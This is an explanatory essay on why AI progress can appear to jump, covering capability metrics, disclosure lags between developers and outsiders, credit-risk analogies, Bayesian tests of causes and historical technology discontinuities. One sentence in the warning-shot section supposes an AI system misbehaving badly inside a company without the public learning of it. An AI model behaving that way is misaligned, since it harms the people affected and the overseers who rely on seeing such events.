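# Apparent jumps in AI progress: technical advances and gaps in what outsiders can see

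## Jumps in capability and jumps in what observers know

AI systems sometimes seem to improve all at once. A score that had risen slowly for years rises sharply, or a company announces a program that can do something no earlier program could. Some of these jumps are sudden advances in the technology, while others are jumps in what people outside the company know, because a developer has made steady progress in private and the public hears about months of it on a single day.

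A case from 2026 involved at least a jump in what observers knew. On 24 February, the AI company Anthropic made an early version of a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, available to its own staff. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and published a *System Card* (2026) reporting its tests of the model. Anthropic described "a striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model and released the new one only to a limited set of partners, for defending software against attack. The blogger Zvi opened his review, *Claude Mythos*, with "Claude Mythos is different." Anthropic's engineers had been working with the model since February, so they learned far less from the announcement than outsiders did.

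Identifying a jump requires a metric and a trend. A metric is a quantity that can be measured the same way each year, such as the top speed of aircraft or, in AI, the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). A trend is the metric's course so far, which can be extended to estimate next year's value. A discontinuity is a departure from that course, and its size is how much earlier the metric reached the new value than the trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures this in years, but months are more convenient for AI. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by one point a month, and a new model beats the last record by nine points one month after it was set. The old trend would have taken nine months to produce that gain, so the model is eight months ahead of trend.

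Unlike a jump, a change in growth rate makes a metric rise faster from then on, without a sudden break at any single release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates one such change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast as before. Given enough time, faster growth moves the metric as far from the old trend as any jump would.

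Surprise is the gap between what an observer expected and what they then saw. Even a regular trend will surprise someone who expected AI to stall, and a discontinuity will not surprise observers who knew about it beforehand.

### How the two main scores are built

Single benchmarks make poor long-run metrics because they wear out. When a benchmark is new, most models score near zero on it. A year or two later the best models crowd near the attainable maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them, a state known as saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many benchmarks onto one scale. They borrowed the idea from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI keeps the result up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. At its core is one equation:

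$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

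A statistical fit estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so if the ECI rises steadily over time, that trend is not built into the method. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

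An ECI of 150 means nothing on its own. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores are meaningful only when comparing models, and a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Old models' scores can shift slightly when new data are added to the fit. The larger limitation is the use of a single number, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity while acknowledging that it cannot capture a model's abilities cleanly. A specialised model can be excellent in its field and still get a low ECI, and a developer that tunes its models for popular benchmarks will get scores that overstate their abilities.

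The other score, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, and first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI model with tools then attempts the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time the humans took, and reads off the task length at which the chance is one half. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ the model's time horizon, the curve is

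$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the steepness. This is the ECI equation again, with $\log h$ in the place of capability and $\log t$ in the place of difficulty. The difference lies in where difficulty comes from. For the ECI it falls out of the models' own scores; for the time horizon it comes from a human with a stopwatch running. The two scores also move together to some extent: when Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the time horizon.

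People often misread the time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, and it doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who already knows the project, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. Success rates also vary widely among METR's own tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

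By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR released a new version in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

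### Who knows what, and when

Neither score can include a system that nobody outside its developer has heard of, so it helps to distinguish the internal frontier from the public frontier. The internal frontier is the capability of the best system any developer has, released or not, and the public frontier is the capability of the best system outsiders know of.

Two delays separate a jump in capability from a jump in what observers know. The disclosure lag is the time between a capability first existing inside a developer and outsiders learning of it. The release lag starts at the same point and lasts until outsiders can use the capability. One lag can end before the other. On 7 April 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview had been publicly described, but very few people could use it.

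Both lags need a starting date, which is hard to define because a developer saves and tests versions of a model throughout its training. One could count from the end of training, the first internal use, or the first test that showed the ability. Claude Mythos Preview was officially announced six weeks after its first internal use. Anthropic had seen signs of strong capabilities earlier, during training, and counting from then gives a longer lag.

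Everything a given observer knows at a given time is that observer's information set. An apparent discontinuity is a jump in what an observer sees that no jump in the underlying capability matches. The same week can therefore contain an apparent discontinuity for one person and an ordinary Tuesday for another. Ranked roughly by how much they see of a given developer's work, the observers are:

1. Staff on the project, along with the company's leaders. They watch test results come in during training and know which methods produced them.
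2. Other employees. Companies keep some work in sealed compartments, so a job there does not bring full knowledge. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, guess that a technical employee still closes more than half of the gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive.
3. Rival developers. Their staff do similar work, so they can make more of a hint than others can, and some companies track rumours about competitors well. Buck reports getting great gossip about one company from friends at another.
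4. Governments and evaluators with access. Before the release of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff and ten business days of access to the model. Some governments test models before release too, and a California law, SB-53, requires companies to report to a state office every three months on risks from models they use internally.
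5. Well-connected researchers. They read what everyone can read, hear rumours and talk to company staff. Buck, who counts himself among them, guesses that joining a leading AI company would be worth about as much to him as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead.
6. The public, who have announcements, released products and published charts.

The middle of this ranking is unstable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and evaluators with that access surely see more of Anthropic than a rival does. Everyone's place also depends on the company. An OpenAI engineer may rank first for OpenAI's next model and third for Anthropic's.

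An evaluator can also learn a great deal while the public learns little, because the evaluator may not be free to publish what it sees. METR used its access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

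### Four causes of a sudden rise

If an outsider charts the best scores they know of and the line rises sharply one month, the rise could have any of four causes, or several at once.

An apparent jump in AI progress may be a technical jump, which is a discontinuity in what the best existing system can do, regardless of who knows about it. For example, a new training method might work far better than the old ones. The best capabilities inside the developer then jump, and the best publicly known capabilities follow when the developer announces the result.

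A sudden jump on a chart of AI progress can also come from a change in disclosure, with no sudden change in the technology. Developers' best internal systems may have improved at their usual pace, but outsiders learned of the progress all at once because a developer broke a long silence, began to publish results it used to keep private, or suffered a leak.

A third possibility is faulty measurement, in which the score moves more than the ability behind it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. Correcting it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so the mistake had made the recent part of the chart too steep. The chart's scale can also mislead. It gives equal height to equal multiples, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes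 to 5 hours. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the first step much easier, because tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model that crosses that range in one go has therefore improved by less than the chart suggests.

The last cause is a poor forecast. Progress may have followed its existing trend while the observer expected less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such case. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, started from the longest measured time horizon, about five hours, and guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The statistical range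 around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so measurement noise, as well as a poor forecast, could account for part of the apparent overshoot.

Gradual technical improvement can produce a sudden jump in capability when a task tolerates few errors. If a job has 100 steps and any single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, finishes the job with probability $p^{100}$. That is 0.6% at $p=0.95$, 37% at $p=0.99$, and 90% at $p=0.999$. An increase of about five percentage points in the success rate on each step therefore takes the model from almost never finishing the job to usually finishing it.

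The jump in output is real, even though $p$ did not change abruptly. Nobody can use a program that completes one job in 170, but plenty of people can use one that completes nine in ten. The share of jobs completed has left its past trend regardless of who is watching, while $p$ has not jumped, so anyone who claims that AI jumped, or did not, has to name the metric. Insiders may not be surprised by the jump, because staff who had tracked $p$ for months could have calculated when it would happen. It would surprise outsiders who saw only finished jobs.

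### Takeoff speed and warning shots

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. People often confuse it with whether progress is discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a shift in the debate from "fast or slow" to "continuous or discontinuous", and quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on what continuity means: before there is "incredibly powerful AI" there will be AI that is "merely very powerful". In his example, AI that could make the economy grow by 50% would come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, probably by some years. The essay adds that the gap of years isn't essential to the definition. A takeoff can be both continuous and fast if every intermediate stage exists but none lasts long.

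A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows observers a danger in time to act. Whether an event is a warning shot depends, like surprise, on who sees it. When an AI system misbehaves badly inside a company, the staff may get a warning shot, but the public does not if nobody outside hears of it until the danger has arrived.

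## How steady progress can look like a jump from outside

A developer that improves its models at a steady rate can appear to outsiders to stall and then jump, because the delay between doing the work and publishing it can vary. A toy model shows how large this effect can be.

### A model with a delay

Suppose capability inside a developer rises by $r$ points a month, so that its level at time $t$ is $C(t)=C_0+rt$. Outsiders learn nothing between releases. Release number $i$ comes at time $t_i$ and shows the level that the developer had reached $L_i$ months earlier, which makes $L_i$ the disclosure lag. (In this model outsiders first hear of a system on the day they can use it, so the release lag is the same.) Outsiders therefore see $C(t_i-L_i)$, and the step from one release to the next is

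$$\text{step}=r\big[(t_i-L_i)-(t_{i-1}-L_{i-1})\big]=r\,(\Delta+L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}})$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of months between the two releases. The visible step is the rate of progress times the interval plus the old lag minus the new lag.

Suppose the best score rises by 15 index points a year, or 1.25 a month. This is close to the actual rate. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

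Suppose progress inside the developer is steady at 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. If releases come every three months and the lag stays the same, each release adds 3.75 points, and outsiders correctly see 15 points a year. If six months pass between releases while the lag falls from six months to two, the new release adds 1.25 × (6 + 6 − 2) = 12.5 points, which works out to an apparent rate of 25 points a year. If three months pass while the lag grows by three months, the new release adds nothing, and progress seems to have stopped.

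A constant lag, whether one month or two years, delays the curve outsiders see but doesn't change its slope. Changes in the lag create false plateaus and false jumps.

The equation also limits how much a changing lag can explain. Measured in months ahead of trend, a false jump equals the fall in the lag, which was four months in the example. Lags can't fall below zero, so a developer that used to wait six months can't appear more than six months ahead of trend for this reason alone. Long stretches of a release chart are much more trustworthy than short ones, because all the lags except the first and last cancel when the steps are added up. Over ten years of releases, a lag that ends six months shorter than it began inflates the average rate by only 5%.

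The lag between finishing a model and releasing it varies. Buck and Anders put it at about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, and think that companies now release most models fairly soon after finishing them, but this could change. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected public release. If the first group is right, the lag will grow just as AI starts to speed up its own development, and the public may see a slowdown. Some participants pointed to pressures the other way, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. One expected companies to keep their strongest model and sell cheaper models trained from it. Frequent releases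 would then hide a long lag, because each new product would show a level of capability that the company had passed some time ago.

An outsider who knew the lag could correct for it by adding $r \times L$ to what the latest release shows. *Information Latency* (Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) proves a general version of this for lenders, insurers and others who have to act on old data. If the data were accurate when collected and the forecaster knows how the quantity tends to move, a delay makes forecasts less certain but does not bias them up or down. Their variance at first grows in proportion to the delay. People outside AI companies seldom know the lag, so they can't rely on this result.

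Subedi and Shrestha also show that the regularity of updates matters as well as their average frequency, because a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If releases come every three months, the latest one is on average 1.5 months old. If the gaps alternate between one month and five, the number of releases per year is the same, but the latest release's average age rises to about 2.2 months.

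### A developer nobody was watching

The interval in the model starts when the observer last looked, but the observer may never have looked at some developers before. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model in May 2024 that scores 124.6 in Epoch AI's data and another in late December that scores 133.1, a pace of about 13 points a year. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which scores 139.7. People who first heard of DeepSeek that week saw a company previously unknown to them within three points of the best public model, OpenAI's o1, while those who had followed its releases saw a gain of 6.6 points in 25 days. That is still a big step, and a change of method probably contributed to it, but DeepSeek was already close behind.

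These two observers differ only because one of them didn't know about DeepSeek's earlier models, even though DeepSeek had published them. R1 also didn't advance the public frontier, because o1 scored higher. A developer nobody is watching can advance that frontier only by revealing a system better than any publicly known one. The size of the jump is then the new system's lead over the previous best, however many years of hidden work came before it.

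### The same problem in credit-risk theory

Economists have worked out a more rigorous version of this problem for corporate bonds. A firm's managers see its finances every day, while its bondholders read only occasional reports. A default that the managers have expected for months may therefore surprise the bondholders.

*Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* (Duffie and Lando, 2001) models a firm whose assets follow a random but continuous path, and whose owners close it when the assets fall to a certain boundary. The owners see the whole path. Bondholders know the boundary, but they see only whether the firm has defaulted and periodic accounting reports that contain random errors.

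A filtration is an observer's information as it grows over time, with nothing forgotten, so what the observer knows on Tuesday includes everything they knew on Monday. Owners and bondholders of the same firm have different filtrations. The time of an event is totally inaccessible to an observer if no series of alarms, each based only on what the observer knows at the time, has any chance of sounding before the event and getting arbitrarily close to it.

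The owners can easily set up such alarms. They set one to ring when the assets come within one unit of the boundary, another at half a unit, another at a third, and so on. The path is continuous, so the assets must pass every alarm on the way down, and the alarms ring closer and closer to the default. Bondholders can't set any of them, because they don't see the assets. They can only work out a rate $\lambda$, such that the chance of default in the next short time $h$ is about $\lambda h$. Duffie and Lando derive it:

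$$\lambda=\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 f'(b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the volatility of the assets, $b$ is the boundary (on a logarithmic scale) and $f$ is the probability density that bondholders assign to the current level of the assets, given what they know. The density is zero at the boundary, and its slope there, $f'(b)$, measures how much probability lies just above it. With perfect information, this rate is zero while the firm survives, because a firm known to be some distance from the boundary has almost no chance of reaching it in the next instant.

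In Duffie and Lando's numerical example, the boundary is at 78, and reported assets are 86.3 both this year and last year. If this year's report is exact, the chance of default within a year is about 2.9%. If it has a typical error of 10%, the chance is about 6.7%, because the assets may already be much closer to the boundary than reported. If investors had perfect information, the bond's price would fall smoothly to its default value as the assets approached the boundary. With imperfect reports, the price drops abruptly, as Duffie and Lando note real bond prices often do.

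This result does not depend on errors in the reports. *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* (Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues, 2004) gives the market less information instead of noisier information. Investors in the model learn whether the firm's cash balance is negative and for how long, but not by how much, and the default is still totally inaccessible to them. *Credit Spreads and Incomplete Information* (Lindset, Lund and Persson, 2008) uses only delay. An observer with lag $k$ assigns the firm the same value at time $t$ that a fully informed observer assigned at $t-k$, which is the constant-lag case above. The extra interest that lenders demand for the risk of default barely changes when everyone has the same delay, but it rises when owners get the information earlier than bondholders, and then stays above zero even for loans about to fall due.

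The same mathematics covers releases at intervals. *Information Asymmetry in Pricing of Credit Derivatives* (2010) uses a single formula in which an investor's information at time $t$ is $\delta(t)$ old. A constant $\delta$ is a pure delay. If $\delta$ instead grows from day to day and resets whenever the firm publishes its accounts, the investor's information advances in steps. *Credit Risk Models with Incomplete Information* treats continuous and discrete delays together as "delayed filtrations". Jarrow and Protter, in *Structural versus Reduced-Form Models*, argue that the two main families of credit-risk model differ essentially in whose information the modeller adopts. Default is usually predictable with the manager's information and usually unpredictable with the market's.

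None of these papers is about AI, so applying them to AI developers is an analogy. It works best for thresholds. Staff can watch a model's scores approach the point where it can do some job unaided, while outsiders can at most estimate the chance that somebody will announce such a model this month. A totally inaccessible event need not be a shock. The bondholders knew that default had a 6.7% chance, but they couldn't predict when it would happen. The analogy is weaker in two ways. The bondholders know the statistical law that the assets follow, whereas outsiders have to guess the rate of AI progress. The bondholders also learn of a default immediately, whereas outsiders may not hear that an AI system has crossed a threshold until months later.

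### Telling the causes apart

A release chart gives one number per release, the size of the step. Allow for a technical jump of $J$ points and a change in measurement error of $e$ points, and the step becomes

$$\text{step}=r\,(\Delta+L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}})+J+e$$

One number isn't enough to work out all the unknowns. The 12.5-point step after six months could come from steady progress at 15 points a year and a lag that fell by four months. If the lag didn't change, the step could come from faster progress at 25 points a year, or from progress at 15 points a year plus either a technical jump worth five points or a score that was five points too high. All four would produce the same chart. Five points also isn't far outside the ordinary scatter. For a new leading model released in late April 2026, the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval was 4.65 points above the trend, or nearly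 four months of progress.

Separating the causes takes evidence from elsewhere, and five tests can help.

1. Later evidence can date the capability. Training records, court documents or staff recollections may show when the developer first had it, and anyone can then redraw the chart with internal dates. A false jump from disclosure disappears from the new chart, and a technical jump stays. This is the most direct test, but usually a slow one, since the public and policymakers know little about systems that companies use only internally, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a way to speed it up: developers would report their internal models' scores on a few benchmarks for software engineering and AI research, which would let outsiders spot jumps in the internal frontier itself.

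2. Rivals may match the result quickly. A competitor can't usually build a comparable model from scratch in a few weeks, so a fast match suggests that the capability was already within reach of more than one company. It is weaker evidence if both companies had just got the same new chips or read the same paper. A long wait suggests that the developer had something the others lacked. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The median stay at the top since February 2024 is about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. But a lead is not a jump, since a company can get ahead by steady work. GPT-4 also had both a long lead and a long lag, so more than one cause may have been at work.

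3. The next models may return to the old line. If they do, the high score was probably an error, or the developer released one model unusually early and then went back to its normal lag. If they carry on at the old slope but at a higher level, the result is ambiguous, because a one-off technical jump and a permanently shorter lag both look like this. Size can then decide: a shift of ten months can't come from a lag that was never longer than six. If the models keep pulling away from the old line, the growth rate has changed.

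4. Inputs may have jumped too. A sudden large increase in the computing power used for training gives a technical jump an obvious cause. Epoch AI combines capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better software. A lack of extra compute proves little, since a new training method may not need any.

5. Unrelated metrics may have moved together. A mistake in one benchmark shouldn't raise scores on others that have different tasks and graders, so a jump that appears on only one metric is suspect. Epoch AI compares the ECI with METR's time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests, among others, when it looks for changes in the pace of progress. Agreement makes a measurement error less likely, but it can't separate a technical jump from a change in disclosure. A model that a developer has held back for a year is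 better at everything when it finally appears.

### One update, with numbers

None of these tests is decisive, so each is best used to adjust the probabilities of the possible causes. Suppose the best public score has clearly departed from its trend. This rules out a poor forecast of normal progress as the explanation. Before looking further, an observer assigns a probability of 0.2 to a technical jump, 0.5 to a change in disclosure and 0.3 to a measurement error. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

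Then a rival matches the score within a month. The observer thinks this had a 0.2 chance if the jump was technical, because copying takes time. They put the chance at 0.5 if the developer had disclosed old progress, since rivals were probably close behind, and also at 0.5 if the jump was a measurement error, since a flawed benchmark may inflate the scores of everyone's newest models.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.04, 0.25 and 0.15, and then divides each product by their sum, 0.44. The new probabilities are about 0.09 for a technical jump, 0.57 for disclosure and 0.34 for measurement. The rival's result more than halves the probability of a technical jump but leaves the odds of disclosure against measurement at five to three.

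If no rival had matched the score within the month, the likelihoods would have been 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the probability of a technical jump would have risen from 0.2 to about 0.29. On these assumptions, a month without a match is therefore weaker evidence than a quick match.

The assumptions matter a good deal. The table varies the likelihoods but keeps the priors and the rival's quick match the same. Each row lists the technical, disclosure and measurement values in that order.

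| Chance of a match within a month under each cause | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 (the example) | 0.09, 0.57, 0.34 |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02, 0.61, 0.37 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17, 0.52, 0.31 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.26, 0.46, 0.28 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.11, 0.71, 0.17 |
| 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.47, 0.28 |

Disclosure remains the most likely cause in every row, but much of its lead comes from its starting probability of 0.5. With the same likelihoods, an observer who started with 0.5 on a technical jump, 0.3 on disclosure and 0.2 on measurement would end at 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29.

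The probability of a technical jump is more sensitive to the assumed likelihoods and can move in either direction. In the row that starts with 0.7, both developers have benefited from the same advance, such as a new generation of chips, so a quick match becomes evidence for a technical jump. The last row has some support in past releases. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models took the lead on the ECI up to June 2026, and a rival's central score matched only two of them within a month, a rate of about 0.15, well below the 0.5 in the example. The lower rate need not change the conclusion, because only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Likelihoods of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.15 give the same answer as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The observer has to decide whether a quick match is even less likely after a technical jump, and 13 releases, most of them ordinary, don't provide enough evidence to tell.

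An observer can use a second test to update these probabilities in the same way, but only if its result is independent of the first, given the cause. Often it isn't, because the rival model that matches the score may also be one of the models used to check whether scores have returned to the old line. An observer who counts that model twice at full weight will be too confident.

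## Jumps in historical technology trends

Older technologies have longer records than AI, so an observer can use them to estimate how often real jumps happen and take that frequency as a starting probability for a technical jump. AI Impacts, a research project that studies history for evidence about AI, spent about five years collecting such records. Katja Grace summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

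### How the study measured a jump

The researchers began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises, and offered rewards of $50 to $500, as Discover magazine reported. For each suggestion, they looked for a metric with historical data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. Many suggestions had no usable data, and the study kept 38 trends in about 21 areas.

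AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers extended each trend. At every new record they took the average rate of progress between two earlier records. They treated the trend as a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else. When growth seemed to have sped up, they kept the old rate for two more records and switched to a faster one at the third. The size of a jump is then

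$$\text{jump in years}=\frac{y_{\text{new}}-y_{\text{old}}}{g}-(t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{old}})$$

where $y$ is the record, $t$ its date and $g$ the past rate of progress per year. For an exponential trend, $y$ is the logarithm of the record. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by over 500 metres. The old trend would have needed about 132 years for that, and two had passed, so the bridge was about 130 years early.

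Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day has a jump of zero.

The study counts jumps of at least ten years, and calls those of at least a hundred "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. This subjective judgment is meant to screen out cases where the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to give much confidence in any particular trend line.

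### What it found

The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

| Event | Metric | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
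| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
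| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, so someone following 50 such trends would expect to see one about every 20 years. These jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. The 0.1% figure gives each trend equal weight. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a lower rate of around 0.02%, because a few trends include thousands of early years with poor data.

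Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked product features, such as the size of ships, which are desirable but not the main point of the product. AI Impacts put 16 trends in this category, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, and none of them had a large jump. AI scores that developers compete on directly may therefore be smoother than the study's average, although six trends is a small sample.

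The growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year from then on. If the pattern holds, an observer who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress than before it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the method may have produced part of the pattern. The researchers kept using the old rate for two records after growth sped up, so the first points of any faster trend could register as jumps.

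### Two jumps that someone could have foreseen

Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners competed for an unofficial speed title, the Blue Riband, and had raised the record in small steps for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was roughly four times the liners' record, a jump that AI Impacts estimates was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

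The transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because planes gained enough range to cross the ocean, not because their speed jumped. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, which liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But the first planes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster for 16 years without affecting the record, and when their range reached 1,600 miles, all those gains in speed entered it on one day. If $s(t)$ is the speed of the best ship, $p(t)$ the speed of the best plane and $T$ the date when planes have enough range, the record jumps by $p(T)-s(T)$, however smoothly both speeds and the range have grown.

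The intercontinental ballistic missile is an even clearer case, because physics ties its speed to its range. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can only go far if it goes fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile that travels a distance $d$ with the least effort has a horizontal speed of

$$v=\sqrt{gd/2}$$

where $g$ is now the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing this comes to about 7,000 knots. The Lockheed Constellation, a propeller airliner, had set a record of 288 knots in 1945. Any ballistic missile able to cross the ocean would therefore beat the aircraft of its day many times over.

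The Soviet R-7 missile flew in August 1957 at around 10,000 knots. Its exact speed is uncertain, but according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the jump would have been less than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Grace argues that an observer who saw rockets gaining speed faster than planes could have forecast this jump. Governments were already considering long-range missiles. The Soviet Union began a large missile programme in May 1946 and named Sergei Korolev chief designer of long-range missiles that August, according to RussianSpaceWeb. *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that American air force leaders in the 1940s also recognised the missile's potential but thought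 it would supplement bombers rather than replace them. However, someone who tracked only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning in either 1919 or 1957.

### Jumps that come from missing records

A gap in the records can make gradual progress look like a jump, but only if progress speeds up during the gap, because the formula subtracts the elapsed time. Suppose a metric rose by one unit a year for a century, then by five units a year for 25 years that left no records. The next surviving record is 125 units higher, so it counts as a 100-year jump. With a record for every year, no single step would have been more than four years ahead of trend. Historians with incomplete records are in much the same position as outsiders waiting for an AI company's next release.

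Gaps in the historical record may have produced two apparent jumps in the productivity of cotton gins, the machines that separate cotton fibre from seeds. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that Whitney's famous 1793 gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, while two obscure earlier designs, recorded in 1747 and 1788, were each over a thousand years ahead. Most of the figures are second- or third-hand claims, dated by when somebody made the claim and not by when somebody built the machine. The earlier trend was also nearly flat, at about 0.05% a year. At that rate productivity takes almost 1,400 years to double, so a gin twice as productive as the last one on record would appear over a thousand years ahead of trend, even if a dozen unrecorded gins came in between. AI Impacts could not tell whether the two jumps were real.

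Book production has a similar problem, because the estimates for Western Europe are a century apart, or half a century after 1500. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates a jump of 180 years for 1500, soon after the invention of the printing press, but also one of 161 years for the year 900, long before the press. With estimates so far apart, people alive at the time may not have noticed any jump. The change in growth rate is easier to believe. The time for book production to double fell from 104 years to 43. Prices are no better, since the series for England has only 32 price quotes from before 1450.

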